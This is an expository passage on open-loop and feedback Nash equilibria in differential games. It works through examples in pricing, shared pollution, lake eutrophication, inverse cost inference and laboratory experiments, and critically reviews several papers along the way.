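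A curvature test detects this mistake because the cost curves downward as the push grows. Zhang and Tsiotras's inertia-corrected solver tests each player's curvature in every direction the constraints allow by counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of one matrix, which is much faster than calculating them. If the curvature is negative during the computation, the solver adds just enough to make it positive, which tends to steer the search away from false solutions. With up to ten random initial guesses, it found a solution that passed the test in every merging game with two to seven cars and in 98% of those with eight. Passing the test shows that no car can do better by slightly changing its own plan, but a very different route might still be better.

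### Planning again and again

The race cars use *receding-horizon* play. The players compute an open-loop equilibrium for the next $T$ units of time, apply only the first part of their plans, observe the state, and compute again. The resulting behaviour depends on the observed state, so it is a feedback rule, but in general it is not the feedback equilibrium.

The difference is easy to calculate in a small game with $dx/dt = u_1+u_2$ and $J_i = ½\int_0^\infty (x^2+u_i^2)\,dt$. The feedback equilibrium in linear rules is $u_i = -0.577x$. If the players continually replan over a horizon $T$ with no terminal cost, they follow

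$$u_i = -\frac{\tanh(\sqrt2\,T)}{\sqrt2}\,x.$$

As the horizon $T$ grows, this rule approaches the open-loop rule, $-0.707x$, so looking further ahead does not bring the players to the feedback equilibrium. At $T \approx 0.81$, it equals the feedback rule.

In 2002, van den Broek proposed choosing the horizon for this purpose, as Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*. But when the state has several components, the rules contain many numbers, and one horizon cannot match them all. Varga and colleagues therefore add weighted terminal costs to the short games. They insert the receding-horizon rules into the Riccati equations for the feedback equilibrium and choose the horizon and weights that minimize the remaining error.

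They also bound the distance $e(t)$ between the two state paths in linear-quadratic games without constraints. Let $\Delta K_i$ be the difference between player $i$'s two rules, written as matrices that multiply the state. Suppose that the state decays at least as fast as $M_Re^{-\lambda_Rt}$ under the receding-horizon rules and $M_Fe^{-\lambda_Ft}$ under the feedback equilibrium, relative to its initial size. Then

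$$\|e(t)\| \;\le\; M_RM_F\,\|x_0\|\,\Big(\sum_i\|B_i\,\Delta K_i\|\Big)\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_Ft}-e^{-\lambda_Rt}}{\lambda_R-\lambda_F},$$

where the fraction becomes $te^{-\lambda_Rt}$ if the two rates are equal. The difference between the rules keeps adding to the error, while the receding-horizon rules make earlier errors die away. In the small game above, with a long horizon and $x_0 = 1$, the bound is exact and peaks at about 0.074.

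Varga and colleagues tested the method on two games:

| | Largest error, horizon only | Largest error, horizon and terminal costs | Bound on the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two state variables** | 0.1397 | 0.0100 | 0.0155 |
| **Four state variables** | 0.0512 | 0.0271 | 0.371 |

The terminal costs help in both games, but in the larger one the bound is almost 14 times the actual error. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the feedback equilibrium, which the players could then use directly. Adjusting the horizon and weights may stop at a local optimum and does not ensure that the resulting rules are stable, so users must check stability separately.

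The method would be most useful in games with constraints, where feedback equilibria are hardest to compute, but the bound does not apply to those games. In Varga and colleagues' constrained example, two players control an oscillator with lower limits on its position and velocity. The receding-horizon rules kept the oscillator within both limits, while the feedback equilibrium of the unconstrained game violated them. Varga and colleagues did not measure how close the result was to a feedback equilibrium of the constrained game.

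## How well does the concept model rational strategic agents?

In an open-loop equilibrium, each player knows everyone's costs, correctly predicts every other player's plan, and optimises over the whole horizon. Players also ignore all new information during the game. Real people and firms don't fully behave this way, but how much that matters varies greatly between games.

### When a plan is a fair description

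Players can reasonably ignore new information if they can't see the state, if the information arrives too late to use, or if changing course is expensive. A government that has written an emissions schedule into law and a company that has ordered a factory are both close to open-loop players. Two drivers merging on a highway are not open-loop players, because each can see the other's car and brake. De Zeeuw notes that observing the state, processing the information and reconsidering a strategy may all be costly, in which case the open-loop equilibrium remains relevant.

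Even a modest cost of monitoring the state justifies ignoring small shocks, but not large ones. In the shared-state example with two players and $T = x_0 = 1$, suppose an unexpected shock moves the state by $s$ at $t = \tfrac12$. A player who notices and adjusts while the other keeps to the plan saves $s^2/6$. For a shock of 0.1, this is 0.0017, or 1.5% of the player's expected cost of $\tfrac19$. For a shock of 0.5, it is 38%.

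A player who can't react to disturbances can still prepare for them. In Engwerda's robust equilibrium, each player plans against an imaginary opponent who disturbs the state and incurs a cost for doing so. That cost reflects how large a disturbance the player expects, or how cautious the player is. Suppose that in the same example a disturbance $w$ costs the imaginary opponent $w^2$ per unit of time. Each player then prepares for a push of 0.2 away from zero and works at 0.4 instead of 0.33. If no disturbance comes, each player's cost is 0.1, which happens to equal what it would be if they minimised their total cost, because caution here corrects their tendency to do too little. Engwerda adds that other concepts are more appropriate when players can observe the disturbance and adapt.

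### Firms that set prices

In some games it makes no difference whether players can react. *Optimal Pricing in a Duopoly* (Feichtinger and Dockner, 1985) describes two firms that share a market. Customers leave firm $i$ at a rate $g_i(p_i)$, which is zero up to some price and rises ever more steeply above it. Firm 1's share $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -g_1(p_1)\,x + g_2(p_2)\,(1-x).$$

With $x_1 = x$ and $x_2 = 1-x$, unit production cost $c_i$, discount rate $r_i$ and a value $S_i$ per unit of final market share, firm $i$ minimises

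$$J_i = -e^{-r_iT}S_i\,x_i(T) - \int_0^T e^{-r_it}(p_i-c_i)\,x_i\,dt.$$

Let $v_i$ be the value to firm $i$ of a larger share. Pontryagin's conditions are

$$v_i\,g_i'(p_i) = 1, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = v_i\,\big[r_i+g_1(p_1)+g_2(p_2)\big] - (p_i-c_i), \qquad v_i(T) = S_i.$$

A higher price earns more from each customer but drives some of them away. Both effects are proportional to the number of customers, so the market share cancels out, and we can calculate the prices backward from $T$ without knowing the share.

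For example, let $g_i = (p_i-c_i)^2$ with no discounting, and let $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = \tfrac14$. The final profit margins are ½ for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2. The product of the two margins stays constant, so in a long game both start near 1. Half a unit of time before the end, they are still 0.92 and 1.08. After that, firm 1 cuts its price sharply to keep its customers, while firm 2 raises its price because it will soon place little value on its customers.

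With discounting and suitably curved functions $g_i$, Feichtinger and Dockner found that both prices rise over time if both firms put little value on their final market shares, and fall if both value them highly. If firm 1's terminal value is moderate and firm 2's is small, firm 1 may first raise its price along with firm 2 and then lower it. Feichtinger and Dockner justify the solution by claiming that each Hamiltonian is jointly concave in the price and the market share. This is not generally true, because the Hamiltonian contains their product, but Arrow's test confirms that the plans are an equilibrium.

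The same price plans are an equilibrium from every initial market share, so they are also a feedback equilibrium. They therefore remain an equilibrium when firms can see their market shares and change their prices, as firms usually can. But this result depends on the assumption that customers leave when their own firm is expensive and never compare prices, which Feichtinger and Dockner call the model's most unrealistic feature. If customers responded to the price difference, the cheaper firm would have to weigh its margin on existing customers against the number of customers it could win from its rival. Its best price would then depend on the market share, and the open-loop and feedback equilibria would generally differ.

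### Countries that share pollution

They do differ in the pollution game, where country $i$'s running cost is $\tfrac12\varphi x^2+\tfrac12u_i^2-\kappa u_i$ and the stock decays at rate $\alpha$. De Zeeuw gives the long-run stock for any number of countries, with discount rate $\rho$:

$$x_{\text{open-loop}} = \frac{N\kappa(\rho+\alpha)}{N\varphi+\alpha(\rho+\alpha)}, \qquad x_{\text{cooperative}} = \frac{N\kappa(\rho+\alpha)}{N^2\varphi+\alpha(\rho+\alpha)}.$$

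The only difference is the extra factor $N$ in the cooperative denominator, because cooperating countries count the damage to everyone. With $\kappa = \varphi = 1$ and $\alpha = \rho = \tfrac12$, the stocks are:

| | 2 countries | 10 countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| **Open-loop equilibrium** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Feedback equilibrium, linear rules** | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| **Countries ignore future damage** | 4 | 20 |

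As more countries join, the open-loop stock levels off at 1, while the stock under linear feedback rules keeps growing because more countries offset any one country's cut.

For some time economists concluded from such results that feedback play was worse for everyone. Then Tsutsui and Mino (1990), in a pricing game, and Dockner and Long (1993), in the pollution game, found additional feedback equilibria with nonlinear rules. In our two-country example, the lowest long-run stock among these equilibria is about 0.63, which is better than the open-loop result. This lowest stock approaches the cooperative stock as the discount rate goes to zero, but countries reach it only if the initial stock is above it, and not too far above. The open-loop equilibrium therefore predicts more pollution than some feedback equilibria and less than others, and we can't tell which feedback equilibrium countries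 will play just from knowing that they can observe the stock.

### Lakes that can get stuck

The choice of equilibrium matters even more when a system has a tipping point. Farms around a lake benefit from activities that release phosphorus, but all of them suffer when the water turns green. In the simplest version of the model,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sum_i u_i - bx + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}, \qquad L_i = cx^2-\ln u_i,$$

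where $x$ is the phosphorus in the water and the last term in the first equation is phosphorus that returns from the mud. The return flow accelerates as the lake gets dirtier, then levels off.

The open-loop conditions for $N$ identical users are the same as those for a single manager who counts only $1/N$ of the damage. With two users, $b = 0.6$, $c = 1$ and a discount rate of 0.03, de Zeeuw reports that phosphorus settles at 0.353 under cooperation. In the open-loop equilibrium, it can settle at 0.393, just below the tipping point of 0.408, or at about 1.58. If the lake starts fairly clean, it stays clean. For a middle range of starting phosphorus levels, there are two open-loop equilibria, one leading to each outcome. Above that range, every open-loop equilibrium leads to the polluted lake.

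Feedback rules can get the lake's users out of a polluted state. In the best feedback equilibrium, phosphorus settles at 0.38 even if the lake starts polluted. However, de Zeeuw warns that the users' welfare is much lower than under cooperation unless the lake starts near this level.

Cai and colleagues used parameters estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and computed one feedback equilibrium for each case. These are their results for two users when the amount of phosphorus in the mud is fixed. Welfare is each user's total payoff, so higher is better, and its range covers all the starting points they considered:

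| | Cooperation | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run phosphorus, less in mud** | 0.85 | 0.95 or 3.81 | 0.88 |
| **Welfare, less in mud** | −43 to −67 | −43 to −86 | −44 to −71 |
| **Long-run phosphorus, more in mud** | 0.60 or 4.65 | 0.63 or 5.28 | 0.62 or 4.68 |
| **Welfare, more in mud** | −49 to −133 | −50 to −140 | −50 to −134 |

Cai and colleagues write that open-loop play consistently gives lower welfare than feedback play. Their figures support this for a lake that starts dirty, but from the best starting point open-loop play gives equal or slightly higher welfare. The table also shows that feedback rules don't guarantee that a polluted lake will recover. With more phosphorus in the mud, even cooperating users leave a badly polluted lake as it is.

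If the phosphorus in the mud can also change, the outcome depends on the number of users. With three users, open-loop play always leads to a polluted lake in the long run, while cooperation and feedback play both lead to a clean one. Cai and colleagues infer that users who follow the feedback equilibrium may need no regulation. This is optimistic because, as they acknowledge, a game may have several feedback equilibria and their method may not find the best one.

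### Regions that need not watch one another

At the other extreme is a game in which players can ignore each other completely. In *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness*, each region has an environmental asset $Q_i$, such as a forest, which regrows at rate $\gamma_i$ and which the region depletes at rate $\alpha_i$. Apart from random shocks,

$$\frac{dQ_i}{dt} = (\gamma_i-\alpha_i)\,Q_i, \qquad L_i = -\ln(\alpha_iQ_i) - \theta_i\ln Q_i - \eta_i\ln\tilde Q,$$

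where $\tilde Q$ is the geometric mean of all the regions' assets. The weight $\theta_i$ measures how much a region cares about its own environment, and $\eta_i$ how much it cares about the global one.

The paper gives depletion rates of $\rho/(1+\theta_i)$ for the open-loop equilibrium and $\rho/(1+\theta_i+\eta_i/N)$ for the feedback equilibrium. For a planner who minimises the regions' total cost, the rate is $\rho/(1+\theta_i+\bar\eta)$, where $\bar\eta$ is the average of the $\eta_i$. With ten identical regions, $\rho = 3\%$, $\theta = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the three rates are 1.5%, 1.36% and 0.75%.

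The first number is wrong because the open-loop derivation leaves out region $i$'s own contribution to the global index, $(\eta_i/N)\ln Q_i$. With that term restored, the open-loop rate is also 1.36%. The two equilibria must coincide here, because taking logarithms splits a region's cost into one part that depends on its own plan and another that depends on everyone else's. Nothing the other regions do can change its best plan, so the regions don't need any beliefs about one another. They still deplete their assets almost twice as fast as the planner would, because each region counts only its own share of the global benefit.

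### Inferring costs from behaviour

In these applications, the modeller chose the costs. In an *inverse game*, the modeller observes behaviour and looks for costs that would make it an equilibrium. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) explains that robotics needs this because agents' objectives are private and must be inferred to predict their movements.

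This is simple in a two-player game with one state variable:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1+u_2, \qquad J_i = \tfrac12g_i\,x(T)^2+\tfrac12\int_0^T(q_ix^2+u_i^2)\,dt.$$

If the players are in an open-loop equilibrium, each control is minus the costate, so

$$u_i(T) = -g_i\,x(T), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = q_i\,x.$$

We can infer how much a player cares about the final state from their final control, and how much they care about the state along the way from how their control changes. One path is enough to infer both if the state is never zero. We have to fix the weight on effort in advance, because multiplying a player's whole cost by a positive number doesn't change their behaviour.

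The same idea works whenever the dynamics are known and each cost is a weighted sum of known terms. For an observed path, Pontryagin's conditions are linear in the weights and the costates, so we can look for the weights that violate them least. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, point out that this problem is convex but requires complete trajectories. When the data have gaps and noise, we can instead look for weights whose equilibrium path comes closest to the observations, which requires solving the game many times.

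A cost term that depends only on the other players' plans does not affect a player's best response, so no one can infer it from data on open-loop equilibrium paths. In the pollution game, for example, someone observing the emissions could not tell whether the countries cared about each other's gains.

Feedback behaviour also leaves the players' costs ambiguous. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) first recovers the players' rules and then looks for costs that satisfy the Riccati equations. Suppose the rules are $u_i = -k_ix$, and player 1's running cost, $\tfrac12(q_1x^2+u_1^2+r_{12}u_2^2)$, may penalise both the state and player 2's effort. Under player 2's rule, $u_2^2 = k_2^2x^2$, so the data determine only the sum $q_1+r_{12}k_2^2$, and the observer can't recover $q_1$ and $r_{12}$ separately.

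For this reason, several methods calculate a set of possible costs. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games with Known and Approximated Cost*, do so for nonlinear games, and *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) does so for linear dynamics with noise. The latter also notes that a game with the inferred costs may have several equilibria, only one of which is the observed behaviour, so even costs that fit perfectly may not predict what the players will do. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) bounds the error from estimating the rules from a limited number of trajectories.

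There may also be no costs that fit. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2022) examines when a given set of rules is an equilibrium for at least one choice of quadratic costs. This matters for the claim that players are rational, because if every possible behaviour could be explained by some costs, finding costs that fit would be no evidence that the players were in equilibrium.

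### Mistaking feedback players for open-loop players

When players react to each other, an observer who assumes open-loop play because it is easier to compute can reach strange conclusions.

Take the shared-state example with two players and $T = x_0 = 1$, where the true weights are $g_i = 1$ and $q_i = 0$. In the feedback equilibrium, each player's effort rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but an open-loop player with these costs would work at a steady rate. To explain the rise, the observer needs a running weight of

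$$q_i(t) = -\frac{1}{(4-3t)^2},$$

which goes from −0.06 at the start to −1 at the end. The observer would conclude that the players enjoy being away from zero until the final moment, when they suddenly want to be close to it. If the observer allows only a terminal cost and matches the final state, the estimate is $g_i = 0.76$ instead of 1. Someone who used that estimate to predict how a player would do alone would expect a final state of 0.57, but the player would reach 0.50.

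Li and colleagues give an example with two agents moving in a plane. The first wants the second to end up at the origin, and the second wants to catch the first. Under open-loop play, the first agent should stand still, since nothing it does can change the second's plan. Under feedback play, it can move to lead the second agent toward the origin. An observer who saw the first agent move and assumed open-loop play would have to suppose that it wanted to go somewhere itself.

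Li and colleagues then turn this into a driving problem, in which one car tries to guide another into a particular lane. The first car's true weights are 0 on its own lane position and 8 on the second car's. In an open-loop equilibrium, the weight of 8 would have no effect on the first car's driving. Li and colleagues tested their method in simulations with noisy and incomplete data from feedback players. As one would hope, since it correctly assumed feedback play, their method was more robust and generalised better than one that assumed open-loop play.

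An undisturbed path may not reveal whether players are using open-loop or feedback strategies. In the pollution game, countries that follow linear feedback rules and have a discount rate of 0.5 produce exactly the same path as open-loop countries with a discount rate of 0.879. An observer who doesn't know the discount rate could therefore mistake the feedback countries for more impatient open-loop ones. An unexpected disturbance would distinguish the two cases, because open-loop countries would carry on as planned.

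### Players who misjudge one another

Most inverse games assume that the players know each other's costs but the observer does not. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) considers two drivers who are each wrong about which lane the other wants. Both drive overcautiously, and neither changes lanes. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's costs would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

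In the tug-of-war, such a mistake can fit the data perfectly. Suppose that each player wrongly believes that the other wants the state to finish at 0. Player 1 plays the equilibrium of the game she thinks she is in and pulls at ⅔, and player 2 pulls equally hard in the other direction. The state stays at 0 and each player's cost is 0.72, lower than the cost of 1 they would each have if they understood each other. An observer who assumes correct beliefs infers that the players want to finish at ⅔ and −⅔ instead of 1 and −1. These targets explain the pulls, but they imply that player 1 alone would bring the state to ⅓, when she would actually bring it to ½.

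Khan and colleagues therefore infer each player's beliefs and costs together. In their model, each player calculates an equilibrium using their own cost and their estimates of everyone else's, then plays their part of it. They report that this explains the behaviour better than standard inference in linear-quadratic games and in a simulated driving scenario. But the best explanation is hard to find because the problem is not convex, even in linear-quadratic games, and their method guarantees only a local solution.

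An observer also has more unknowns to estimate. If player 1's target is $c_1$ and she believes that player 2's is $\hat c_2$, she pulls at $(2c_1-\hat c_2)/3$. A pull of ⅔ could mean a target of 1 and a belief of 0, or a target of ⅔ and a belief of −⅔. Watching her play from other starting points doesn't help, because her pull always depends on the same combination of the two numbers. Watching a game of a different length would help if her beliefs stayed the same, because the combination changes with the horizon. Khan and colleagues note more generally that data can't improve an estimate of a player's belief if her behaviour is insensitive to it.

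### How players might reach an equilibrium

Players who know all the costs still have to work out one another's plans. People usually reason only a few steps ahead, and whether that is enough depends on the game. In the tug-of-war, a player who starts from no pull and reasons three steps ahead pulls at ⅞, close to the equilibrium pull of 1. In the doubling example with $T = 2$, each step leads farther from the equilibrium. If the best-response map is a contraction, limited reasoning is a minor objection, and players who adjust to what the others did in the previous game will also reach the equilibrium. If it isn't, there is little reason to expect the equilibrium unless players have some other guide to what to do.

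Having several equilibria creates a different problem. In the middle range of the lake game, a user's best plan depends on whether they expect the others to keep the lake clean or give up on it. De Zeeuw replies that identical users can coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. This is plausible if they can talk beforehand, but it assumes more than that each player responds optimally to the others. If the users differ, they may not agree on which equilibrium is best.

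### What people do in experiments

Laboratory games offer a more direct check, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *An experimental study of a common property renewable resource game in continuous time* (Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun, 2017), pairs of subjects extracted a shared resource that regrows. The pairs settled at several different resource levels. Their strategies varied and had some features of the equilibrium strategies. Rules of thumb led to resource levels similar to those in the best equilibrium.

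Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments*, compared subjects who could adjust at any time with subjects who acted in separate rounds. The two groups behaved alike when subjects played alone. In pairs, significantly more of those who acted in rounds were myopic and ended up with little of the resource left. Both the open-loop and the feedback equilibrium assume that players look ahead, and at least some people do not. The effect of myopia can be much larger than the difference between the two equilibria. In the two-country pollution game, for example, ignoring future damage raises the long-run stock far more than switching from open-loop plans to linear feedback rules.

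People may come closer to a Nash equilibrium in physical tasks than in tasks that require calculation. In *Nash equilibria in multi-agent motor interactions* (2009), Braun, Ortega and Wolpert turned the prisoners' dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which each player felt forces that depended on both players' movements. Pairs of people mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium, while individuals who played both roles, using both hands, found the cooperative solution. This supports the idea that separate players reach a Nash equilibrium by adjusting to each other, but it is not evidence that they follow fixed plans, because they could feel what was happening and respond.

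Testing the open-loop equilibrium itself would require hiding the state from some subjects and showing it to others. In the shared-state example, subjects who can't see the state should work at a steady rate, while those who can see it should start more slowly and then speed up.
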